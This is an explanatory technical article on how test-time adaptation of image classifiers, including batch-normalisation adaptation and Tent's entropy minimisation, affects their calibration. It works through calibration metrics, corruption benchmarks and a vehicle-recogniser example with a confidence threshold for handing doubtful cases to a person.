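# How Test-Time Adaptation Changes the Calibration of Perception Models

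## What are test-time adaptation and calibration?

Test-time adaptation (TTA) updates a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, based on the unlabelled data it is processing. Researchers developed it mainly for perception models such as image classifiers, which lose accuracy when fog, a worn sensor or unfamiliar ground makes their inputs look unlike the training images. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. When a calibrated model gives answers at 90% probability, nine in ten of them are correct. An update that changes a model's answers also changes its probabilities, and without labels nobody can check directly whether answers given at 90% are still right nine times in ten.

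### Confidence and covariate shift

For each input, a classifier computes one score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of about 1.0 gives a confidence of 0.73, and a gap of about 2.9 gives 0.95.

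Softmax makes the outputs positive and makes them sum to one, but it doesn't make them match real frequencies, and often they don't. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an older five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate but overconfident, meaning that its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Underconfidence is the reverse. The paper links overconfidence to larger models and weaker regularisation, but does not claim that these cause it.

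That comparison used test images of the same kind as the training images, but in the field the images change. The usual formal description is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $x$ differs between training and use, $p(x) \neq q(x)$, but the correct label for a given input stays the same, $p(y \mid x) = q(y \mid x)$. The standard example is a model trained on clear-weather driving and then used in fog, which changes how a car looks but not its correct label. Under label shift, the mix of classes changes instead, as when a screening model is used in a region where the disease is more common.

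The natural baseline for an adapted model is the source model, meaning the trained model before any adaptation. The source model's confidence can be unreliable on distorted images. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) applied 16 kinds of image distortion at five intensities to CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), and found that both accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortion grew. If the models had stayed well calibrated, their confidence would have fallen in step with their accuracy. Correcting the confidences beforehand on undistorted validation images helped at mild intensities, but calibration error still rose steeply at strong ones. A fair assessment of an adapted model's calibration therefore compares it with that of the source model, which may also be poor.

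### What adaptation does, and when it resets

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) set out the version of the problem that most later work follows, called fully test-time adaptation, in which the method has only the trained model and the incoming unlabelled data. Among older approaches, domain adaptation also needs the labelled training data, and test-time training adds an auxiliary task to the original training run.

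Two kinds of update are common. BN adaptation uses the test data to recompute the means and variances in the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each feature channel. Entropy minimisation trains the model to make its own predictions on the test data more certain. Tent does both but leaves most of the network's weights unchanged.

The gains in accuracy can be large. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues cut the error from 40.8% for the source model to 14.3%, and on the CIFAR-100 equivalent from 67.2% to 37.3%. In these runs the model adapted on the test set before making its predictions, which is easier than predicting as the data arrives. Adaptation doesn't always help, however. When they moved a model from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, adaptation raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

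A TTA result also depends on how long the model keeps its updates. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, treat this as a choice separate from the update method, and the literature has settled on three protocols:

- Single condition. The model adapts to one fixed kind of shift, such as fog, and goes back to the source weights before the next kind begins.
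- Episodic. The model adapts to one input, predicts, and goes back to the source weights at once. A bad update cannot harm later predictions, and a good one cannot help them.
- Continual. The model never goes back. Whatever it picked up in fog, useful or not, it carries into snow.

The standard continual test, described in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), presents 15 kinds of image corruption in a fixed order without telling the model when the corruption changes. The CIFAR versions use 10,000 images per corruption, or 150,000 in total, and some studies repeat the whole sequence ten times. The same method can run under more than one protocol, so a calibration result for Tent is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model was reset between corruptions. The continual protocol seems the closest match for a deployed system, because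 the single-condition protocol assumes that somebody knows when the conditions have changed.

### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as follows. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Then

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 should be correct. No finite test set can verify this at every confidence value $p$, so researchers sort predictions into confidence bins, for instance ten bins of width 0.1, and compute the accuracy and average confidence in each. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so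 a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. A bin that holds 200 of 1,000 predictions, with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the total.

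ECE is the most common calibration metric in the TTA literature, but it has several weaknesses. It uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Telling which requires comparing average confidence with accuracy. Errors within a bin can also cancel. If half of a bin's predictions have confidence 0.92 and are always right, and the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 90% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so it adds nothing to ECE. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) lists this cancellation, along with bias from the binning itself, among the known faults of ECE with a fixed set of bins. ECE also depends on the number of bins, so values from different papers may not be comparable. For example, Nado, Padhy and colleagues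 (2020) used 10 bins on CIFAR-10 and 30 on ImageNet in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*.

A more serious problem is that a useless model can have an excellent ECE. Suppose 70% of the vehicles in a stream of images are trucks, and a model ignores the images and always outputs "truck" with confidence 0.7. It is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero apart from sampling error, which is roughly 0.01 on 1,000 images. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) calls such a classifier "perfectly-calibrated but useless". *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that a forecaster who always gives the base rate can even get a lower measured ECE than one who reports the true probability for each case. ECE therefore needs to be reported alongside accuracy, especially under TTA, where a single update can change both.

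Two other scores avoid this trap because they are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\bigr)^2$$

averaged over the test set. This is the version that Ovadia and colleagues use. Nado and colleagues define it as the plain squared distance, without the division by $K$, which makes the figure ten times larger on a ten-class problem. The score splits into uncertainty, minus resolution, plus reliability. Reliability is the calibration part, and resolution measures how far the model's predictions separate one case from another. The truck model has perfect reliability and no resolution at all.

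Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigned to the true class. It rises steeply for confident mistakes. In a two-class problem, a wrong answer has a loss of 1.3 at confidence 0.73, 3.0 at 0.95, and 4.6 at 0.99. NLL is therefore sensitive to overconfidence, but a few extreme cases can dominate the average.

### The corruption benchmarks

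Most of the evidence on TTA comes from three artificial test sets. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the ImageNet validation images and damaged them by algorithm in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity, to make ImageNet-C. They did the same to CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100-C follows the same recipe. The corruptions fall into four groups:

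| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Many of these corruptions imitate the effects of physical causes. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost forms when ice crystals coat a lens. Some papers count 19 corruptions because Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied one extra type per group. Each corrupted image keeps its original label, so the benchmark has covariate shift by construction.

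Hendrycks and Dietterich scored models across all five severities, but later TTA papers often test only at severity 5. Maharana and colleagues describe severity 5 as "the most challenging", and *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses it for all its experiments because earlier work did. Another reason to use it is that the source model does worst there, which leaves the most room for an adaptation method to show a gain. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an error rate of 23.9% for a standard 50-layer network on clean ImageNet images, while Maharana and colleagues report 82.0% error without adaptation at severity 5.

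Relying on severity 5 has drawbacks. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for a different image task, leaves it out because the damage often hides the object. If nobody could name the object in the damaged image, it is doubtful that the correct label is unchanged, as covariate shift assumes. Maharana and colleagues add that real shifts are open-ended and often arrive in combination, whereas the severity-5 benchmark applies one worst-case corruption at a time, uniformly. We suspect that severity-5 results show fairly well which method copes best with gross damage, but are a weak guide to how any method behaves in light haze.

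### Handing cases to a person

A recognition system on a vehicle or drone may have to work with dust on the lens, a degraded sensor, or terrain that was missing from its training images. Wang and colleagues make the general argument for adapting in such cases. The system has to keep working before anyone can collect and label new data, and the original training data may not be available. The same system may also have a hand-off threshold, a confidence below which it passes the case to a person. Guo and colleagues describe a medical equivalent, in which a doctor takes over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. A threshold takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it uses only the confidence number, so its reliability depends on how accurate that number is.

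In an invented example, a recogniser classifies vehicles as military or civilian and produces 1,000 detections. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.95 and the other 400 a confidence of 0.73. Each group's accuracy equals its confidence, so ECE is 0. The recogniser is right on 570 detections in the first group and 292 in the second, an overall accuracy of 86.2%. With a hand-off threshold of 0.85, a person reviews the 400 less confident detections, which include 108 of the 138 errors. The other 30 errors are not reviewed.

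Suppose we kept every prediction the same but replaced both confidence values with the overall accuracy, 0.862. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, calls this kind of modification "absurd" because it leaves accuracy and ECE unchanged while discarding all the model's information about individual cases.

| | Two confidence levels | Same confidence for all |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 86.2% |
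| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.107 | 0.119 |
| NLL | 0.352 | 0.401 |
| Detections sent to a person | 400 | 0 |
| Errors that pass unseen | 30 | 138 |

The Brier score and NLL worsen modestly, but the hand-off fails completely because no threshold can separate good detections from bad ones any more. Raising the threshold above 0.862 would send all 1,000 detections to the person.

In the original version, the operator can expect about 30 mistakes among the 600 detections without using any labels, because each detection has a 5% chance of being wrong. This estimate is reliable only while detections with a confidence of 0.95 are correct about 95% of the time.

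## What happens to confidence when only the batch-normalisation statistics are updated?

BN adaptation is the mildest of the common updates because it trains no parameters. On heavily corrupted images, where the source model tends to be overconfident, it usually raises accuracy and lowers confidence a little, which improves calibration. But the new means and variances are computed from the test batch, so a batch that is too small or mostly one class can make the model worse than it would be without adaptation.

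### How stored statistics misplace activations

For an activation $x$ in channel $c$, a batch-normalisation (BN) layer computes

$$\hat{x}_c = \frac{x_c - \mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_c = \gamma_c\,\hat{x}_c + \beta_c$$

The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are computed over every image in the batch and every position in each image. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale $\gamma_c$ and shift $\beta_c$ in training. During training, the layer computes $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ from the current batch and keeps a running average of them. After training, it normally uses the stored averages, so the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch. BN adaptation computes the statistics from the current batch instead.

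Suppose one channel of a vehicle recogniser responds to trucks. In clear weather its activation is about 4 for a truck and 0 for a car, give or take 0.1. If the training data has equal numbers of each, batch normalisation stores a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so trucks normalise to +1 and cars to −1. If the truck logit minus the car logit is 2.9 times the normalised value, the model labels both correctly at confidence 0.95.

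Suppose fog adds 3 to every activation, giving 7 for trucks and 3 for cars. Normalising with the stored statistics turns these into 2.5 and 0.5. Both are positive, so the model classifies everything as a truck, with confidence above 0.99 for the real trucks and 0.81 for the cars. A foggy batch with equal numbers of trucks and cars has mean 5 and standard deviation 2. Normalising with those values returns trucks to +1 and cars to −1, and the model again classifies both correctly, with confidence 0.95.

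Nado and colleagues measured this displacement in a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10-C. The Brier score worsened as the last hidden layer's activations moved further from their training range, and recomputing the statistics brought most activations back into that range. On ImageNet-C, recomputing the statistics slightly lowered a 50-layer network's confidence and made it more accurate at each confidence level, without making it underconfident.

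### The variance as a temperature

Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by one number, the temperature, usually chosen on labelled validation data. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. Nado and colleagues point out that the BN denominator does something similar. If the last BN layer divides by a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, a logit gap of 2.9 shrinks to about 1.45 and the confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.81. BN computes this divisor from the batch, without labels.

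A divisor recomputed from incoming data has an advantage over a fixed one when conditions change. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* reports a test of a fixed model on 15 corruptions in turn. The model's reliability diagrams for the first and last 1,000 images differed markedly, although ECE was about 20% both times, so a single temperature would have suited them badly. In Nado and colleagues' experiments, ordinary temperature scaling with stored statistics did worse under corruption than BN adaptation.

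Unlike a single temperature, which never changes which class comes first, BN adaptation rescales each channel differently and so changes predictions as well as confidence. It also has to act throughout the network. When Nado and colleagues used batch statistics only in the last BN layer and stored statistics in the others, the model did worse than with no adaptation. A network they trained with a single BN layer, just before the output, kept most but not all of the calibration gain.

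### What the first experiments found

Earlier work on domain adaptation recomputed batch-normalisation statistics over a whole target dataset. Nado and colleagues recomputed them on small batches at prediction time and measured calibration. They tested 19 corruptions at five intensities, with batches of 500 images for CIFAR-10-C and 100 for ImageNet-C, and compared single networks, temperature-scaled networks and ensembles that averaged the outputs of ten networks. Recomputing the statistics generally improved calibration and accuracy on the corrupted sets.

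Their results on two sets of natural photographs were less clear. ImageNet-v2 is a new collection that imitates the original ImageNet test set, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

| Test set and model | Accuracy, stored → batch statistics | ECE, stored → batch statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2, single 50-layer network | 62.02% → 58.32% | 0.085 → 0.065 |
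| ImageNet-v2, ensemble of ten | 65.50% → 62.08% | 0.020 → 0.026 |
| ImageNet-A, single 121-layer network | 1.80% → 1.87% | 0.407 → 0.290 |

The ImageNet-v2 photographs resemble the training images, so the stored statistics were still right and the batch statistics were a noisier estimate of the same thing. With the batch statistics, the single network became less accurate but better calibrated. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence fell from about 70.5% to 64.8%, which is more than its accuracy fell. Its Brier score got about 6% worse, which suggests that the network became worse at separating its good predictions from its bad ones.

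The ImageNet-A result is an improvement only in a narrow sense, because a model that is right less than 2% of the time and has an ECE of 0.290 still has an average confidence of about 31%.

The ensemble's ECE worsened on ImageNet-v2 and on ImageNet-C, where the ensemble had its best accuracy and Brier score. Nado and colleagues attribute this to the number of ECE bins. Another possible explanation is that averaging ten networks already lowers confidence, and BN adaptation then lowers it too far. Their data don't show which explanation is right, but BN adaptation should probably not be assumed to help a model that is already well calibrated.

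Batches of about 100 images gave most of the benefit on CIFAR-10-C, which makes the method easier to deploy. Nado and colleagues also found that performance dropped only slightly when they computed the statistics on the first batch of each corrupted set and then froze them. A system could therefore adapt once when fog sets in and then classify images one at a time, as long as it receives a signal that the fog has arrived.

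### Which shifts it can correct

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, reached similar conclusions about accuracy at the same time. They measured mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a model's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet, and averages over the corruptions. For a standard 50-layer network, BN adaptation lowered mCE from 76.7% to 62.2% and raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. It improved all 25 architectures they tried. They infer that corruption does not destroy the features these models rely on, since correcting a mean and a variance could not restore lost information.

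Several of their tests found no such gain:

- On ImageNet-A the error of a 50-layer network stayed above 99%.
- On ImageNet-v2 there was no systematic shift to correct, and accuracy did not improve.
- When they shuffled the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, the error went from 61.1% to 60.9%.

The shuffled result may be compatible with the seemingly conflicting finding of Nado and colleagues, who mixed up to 19 corruptions and still got better calibration from batch statistics than from stored ones. A single mean cannot suit both fog and noise, so accuracy gains little. But activations vary widely in a mixed batch, and dividing by their larger standard deviation could still lower the model's confidence.

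BN adaptation also stops helping after very large-scale pre-training. Nado and colleagues tried it on Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million additional images, and both accuracy and calibration got worse. Schneider and colleagues found no accuracy benefit in networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The smaller network's mCE barely changed (51.7% to 51.6%), and the larger one's rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. This is probably because such a large training set already contains images resembling the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics are better than any estimate from a small batch.

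Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran BN adaptation on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. At severity 5 it raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 79.6%. It did worse than the source model in 7 of the 75 combinations, all of them mild cases of brightness, fog, contrast or defocus blur in which the source model was already at least 90% accurate. The average gain was 25.9 percentage points on noise but only 4.6 on weather corruptions, which are probably more relevant to a vehicle-mounted camera. They did not measure calibration.

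### Small batches

Batch statistics estimated from only a few images are inaccurate. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, a batch needed about 8 images before its statistics worked better than the stored ones, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32 images. Guha Majumdar and Saha measured average accuracies of 82.3%, 83.4% and 83.6% at batch sizes of 32, 128 and 512, compared with 68.5% for the source model.

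With a batch of one, a convolutional layer can still average over the positions within the image, but subtracting the image's own channel mean removes any information in that channel's overall level. Networks that always normalise this way use instance normalisation. Nado and colleagues found that these networks were better calibrated under corruption than ordinary BN networks, but less accurate.

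Schneider and colleagues deal with small batches by mixing the training mean $\mu_s$ with the mean $\mu_t$ of a test batch of $n$ images:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

The variance is treated the same way. $N$ is a pseudo sample size, the number of images the training statistics count for. With $N = 16$ and a single test image, the training statistics keep 94% of the weight, and even this small adjustment lowered mCE from 76.7% to 71.4%.

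A short calculation shows what $N$ should depend on. Let $\mu_t$ now be the true mean under the new conditions and $\sigma_t^2$ the true variance. Considering the mean alone, the expected squared error of the mixture is

$$\frac{N^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2 + n\,\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2}$$

The first term is the bias from the outdated training mean, and the second is the noise from the small batch. Whatever the batch size, the error is smallest at $N = \sigma_t^2/(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$. A shift of half a standard deviation gives $N = 4$, and a shift of a quarter gives $N = 16$. Schneider and colleagues derive a fuller bound that includes the variance, and suggest $N$ between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to skewed activations.

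All of this assumes that the batch is a fair sample of the new conditions. A camera following a convoy does not supply one.

### Batches dominated by one class

Normalisation removes whatever the images in a batch have in common. Under fog that is the fog. If every image shows a truck, it is also the evidence that they are trucks. In the foggy example, with $\epsilon$ ignored, three batches of ten vehicles come out as follows:

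| Batch of ten | Stored statistics | Batch statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trucks, 5 cars | trucks right at over 0.99, cars labelled "truck" at 0.81 | all right at 0.95 |
| 9 trucks, 1 car | trucks right at over 0.99, car labelled "truck" at 0.81 | trucks right at about 0.72, car right at over 0.99 |
| 10 trucks | all right at over 0.99 | half right at 0.95, half labelled "car" at 0.95 |

In the last batch, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is only 0.1, so a truck at 6.9 normalises to −1, the value that a car had in training. The layer has scaled up meaningless variation so much that it looks like a difference between classes.

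The errors in confidence run in opposite directions. With nine trucks and a car the model becomes underconfident, and a hand-off threshold of 0.85 sends nine correct detections to a person. With ten trucks it is right half the time at confidence 0.95, and five errors pass unseen. (An opponent who can place images in the batch could cause such distortions deliberately.)

Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, observed the one-class failure in a real network. When they adapted a CIFAR-10 model on images from a single class, the model did very poorly on that class. Their CIFAR experiments used batches of 500, so a large batch does not prevent the failure if its classes are heavily imbalanced.

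Such batches are common in video, since consecutive frames tend to show the same things. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) compared a shuffled test stream with one in which images of the same class tend to arrive together, using batches of 64 at severity 5. The table gives error rates.

| Benchmark | Source model | BN adaptation, shuffled stream | BN adaptation, correlated stream |
|---|---|---|---|
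| CIFAR-10-C | 42.3% | 21.6% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 66.6% | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 86.1% | 76.0% | 96.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the same update nearly doubles the error when the stream is correlated and halves it in the other ordering. The harm is smaller on CIFAR-100-C, perhaps because a batch drawn from 100 classes still contains a fair mixture. Gong and colleagues also tested KITTI driving footage with artificial rain, keeping the frames in their natural order, and BN adaptation raised the error from 12.3% to 35.4%. Of these tests, this one is closest to a vehicle-mounted recogniser, and its result is a reason not to switch the method on by default. Larger batches recovered much of the lost accuracy on the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream but slowed predictions.

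### Replacing only part of the statistics

Mixing in the training statistics also protects against batches with unbalanced classes, but Schneider and colleagues' formula gives those statistics less weight as the batch grows, even if every image shows a truck. *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* (You, Li and Zhao, 2021) instead gives them a fixed weight $\alpha$, typically 0.9 for classification. In that paper's experiments, replacing the training statistics entirely with those of the test batch lowered accuracy on three benchmarks whose test images come from a source or style absent from training. On one of these, VLCS, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.9%.

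A new classifier trained with labels on the adapted network's features made fewer errors than one trained on the unadapted features. The adapted features were therefore more informative, but they no longer matched the original network's learned weights. Replacing only part of the statistics keeps more of that match. With a weight of 0.7, a model trained on synthetic street scenes improved from 28.4% to 43.9% at segmenting real ones.

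In the fog example, an equal mixture of stored and batch statistics labels every vehicle correctly in all three batches. But if the fog adds 6 instead of 3, the mixture again labels the cars in the balanced batch as trucks. No fixed weight is right for both fog and convoys, because either can raise the channel mean, and the mean alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Other methods choose more selectively what to replace:

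- Vianna and colleagues use the labelled training data to score how strongly each channel responds to particular classes. The most sensitive channels keep their stored statistics, and the share kept rises from none in the first BN layer to all in the last.
- Gong and colleagues compare each image's own statistics with the stored ones and correct only when the difference is larger than chance would explain. This alone gave an error of 24.6% on CIFAR-10-C in both the shuffled and the correlated stream. It requires training the network with the modified layer from the start.
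- *MixNorm* (2021) is aimed at small batches and streams of mixed corruptions. Its tests suggest that plain batch statistics may still be better when the batch is large and uniform.

Gong and colleagues report that a single threshold setting for their layer worked across all their experiments, but *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) calls such layers "highly sensitive" to the choice of threshold.

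The effect of partial replacement on confidence is less certain, because the results above measure only accuracy and error rates. A weight of 0.9 on the training statistics probably gives up much of the softening of confidence along with the risk. Vianna and colleagues' scheme also leaves the last layers unadapted because they are the most sensitive to the class mix, but Nado and colleagues' results with a single-layer network suggest that normalisation just before the output helps calibration a lot.

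### Models without batch normalisation

Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which computes a mean and variance across the features of a single input in both training and use. The layer stores no training statistics to recompute, and neither the size nor the class mix of the batch affects the prediction. An entropy-minimising method can still train the layer's learned scales and shifts.

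Layer normalisation does not remove the underlying problem. Subtracting the mean of an image's features cancels the effect of fog if the fog raises them all equally, but the distortion stays if it raises only some of them. Schneider and colleagues tested a relative of layer normalisation, group normalisation, which computes statistics over groups of channels within one image. A 50-layer network with group normalisation had an mCE of 72.4%, compared with 76.7% for the BN version without adaptation and 62.2% for the BN version with adaptation. On the shuffled corruptions, the group-normalised network had a lower error than the adapted BN network, at 57.3% against 60.9%.

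## Why does minimising entropy push confidence up?

Entropy minimisation can make a model more confident by separating the classes better, which also improves accuracy, or by enlarging the logits, which may not correct any predictions. The entropy gradient favours larger logits even when the model is perfectly calibrated, so the training objective tends to make the model overconfident.

### One step of Tent

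For one image, the entropy of the model's output is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. The maximum is 0.69 for two classes and 6.9 for 1,000. Tent does the following for each batch of unlabelled images:

1. The model makes its predictions with BN adaptation.
2. Tent averages the entropy of those predictions over the batch.
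3. It computes the gradient of that average with respect to the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ of the normalisation layers. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the others stay fixed.
4. It moves each $\gamma$ and $\beta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy.

The update comes after the predictions, so by default it affects only the next batch. Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 images on ImageNet and 128 on the smaller datasets. On ImageNet-C, the error averaged over all severities was 49.9% with BN adaptation alone and 44.0% with Tent adapting as the images arrived.

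Tent needs a batch because minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, giving all the probability to the most likely class. Images in a batch share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which makes that solution harder to reach. Updating only these parameters also matters. When Wang and colleagues trained all the weights, the model never improved on the source model, and when they trained only the last layer, it improved at first and then got worse with more steps.

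### The case for training on entropy

Tent minimises entropy because predictions with lower entropy have lower error rates on CIFAR-100-C. Entropy and loss also both rise with the severity of the corruption. Wang and colleagues infer that adaptation can use a model's certainty in place of labels.

There is also a theoretical argument for minimising entropy. Entropy is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) a model would get if the true labels were drawn at random from its own probabilities. For a calibrated two-class model, average entropy therefore equals average NLL. In the example of 1,000 detections, both are 0.352. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), a survey, cites a proof that entropy is the most suitable adaptation loss for a model trained with cross-entropy, which is the NLL on labelled training data.

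Both arguments concern a fixed model. They support using entropy to rank predictions or estimate how badly a model is doing, but they do not show that changing the model to lower its entropy will also lower its error. Wang and colleagues checked this on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C. Entropy and loss both fell in most of them, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22.

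### How the gradient acts on confidence

Suppose we multiply all the logits $z_k$ by a positive number $b$. This is temperature scaling with a temperature of $1/b$, so no decision changes. The probabilities become $p_k = e^{b z_k}/Z$, where $Z = \sum_j e^{b z_j}$, and the entropy is

$$H = \ln Z - b\,\mathbb{E}[z]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is the average logit, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The derivative of $\ln Z$ with respect to $b$ is $\mathbb{E}[z]$, and the derivative of $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is the variance of the logits under the same weights. The $\mathbb{E}[z]$ terms cancel, leaving

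$$\frac{dH}{db} = -b\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

This variance is zero only if all the logits are equal. Otherwise it is positive, and scaling up the logits lowers the entropy.

With two classes, let $m$ be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other, and $p$ the confidence. Then

$$\frac{dH}{dm} = -m\,p(1-p)$$

Gradient descent on entropy therefore pushes the margin $m$ up with strength $m\,p(1-p)$:

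| Confidence | Logit margin | Upward push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.007 |

The push is strongest near a confidence of 82%. It is zero at 50%, where the two classes are tied, and fades as confidence approaches 100%. This is awkward for a system with a hand-off threshold of 85%, because predictions near the threshold are pushed hardest.

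With labels, the gradient of NLL pushes the margin up by $1-p$ when the prediction is right and down by $p$ when it is wrong. If a model makes 100 detections at confidence 0.95 and 95 are right, each correct detection pushes the margin up by 0.05 and each of the five errors pushes it down by 0.95. These sum to zero, so the calibrated model's confidence stays the same. Entropy minimisation pushes the margin up by 0.14 for all 100 detections, including the five errors.

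The peak at 82% is specific to two classes. If there are 1,000 classes and the 999 losing ones have equal logits, the push is strongest near 57% and is still strong at 30%. This fits the remark in *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* that low-confidence predictions can often dominate the gradient. For any number of classes, the gradient with respect to a single logit is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\ln p_k + H)$$

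A gradient descent step on the entropy $H$ raises the logits of classes whose probability exceeds $e^{-H}$ and lowers the rest. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) compares this to pseudo-labelling, which trains the model on its own top answers as if they were correct labels. The push weakens as the model nears certainty. *Domain Alignment Meets Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) treats this as a defect and adopts a loss that, with two classes, pushes equally hard at every confidence.

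### The 1,000 detections with doubled logits

Doubling the logits of the recogniser in the earlier example raises the confidence of the 600 detections at 0.95 to about 0.997 and of the 400 at 0.73 to about 0.88. The factor of two is only for illustration.

| | Original | Logits doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Mean entropy | 0.352 | 0.158 |
| NLL | 0.352 | 0.444 |
| Brier score | 0.107 | 0.118 |
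| ECE | 0 | 0.09 |
| Detections sent to a person (threshold 0.85) | 400 | 0 |
| Errors that pass unseen | 30 | 138 |

Tent has cut entropy by more than half, but the NLL, which needs labels to compute, has risen. Entropy was an accurate estimate of the NLL only while the model was calibrated, and lowering entropy in this way destroyed the calibration. The NLL is now higher than the 0.401 of the recogniser that gave every detection the same confidence.

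The damage to the hand-off is subtler than in the earlier case. The 400 doubtful detections still have lower confidence than the other 600, so a threshold of 0.97 would do what 0.85 did before. But to choose that threshold, the operator would need to know that the logits had doubled, and they can't tell this from the output. Based on the stated confidences, the operator would expect about 50 errors among the 1,000 detections, but there are 138.

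### Better features or larger logits

The same gradient can also improve a model. Suppose, for example, that a recogniser's last normalisation layer has two channels. After normalisation, channel A is +1 for trucks and −1 for cars. Channel B responds to image grain and is +1 or −1 at random. The channels have scales $\gamma$ of 2 and 1, and the truck logit minus the car logit is $2A + B$, so the model labels every vehicle correctly. Its confidence is 0.95 when the channels agree and 0.73 when they disagree.

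The entropy gradient raises the scale of A with a push of 0.17 and lowers the scale of B with a push of 0.03. Shrinking B lowers confidence on images where the channels agree but raises it more where they disagree, because the push is stronger at a confidence of 0.73 than at 0.95. The model relies less on grain, and its higher confidence is justified because it was initially underconfident.

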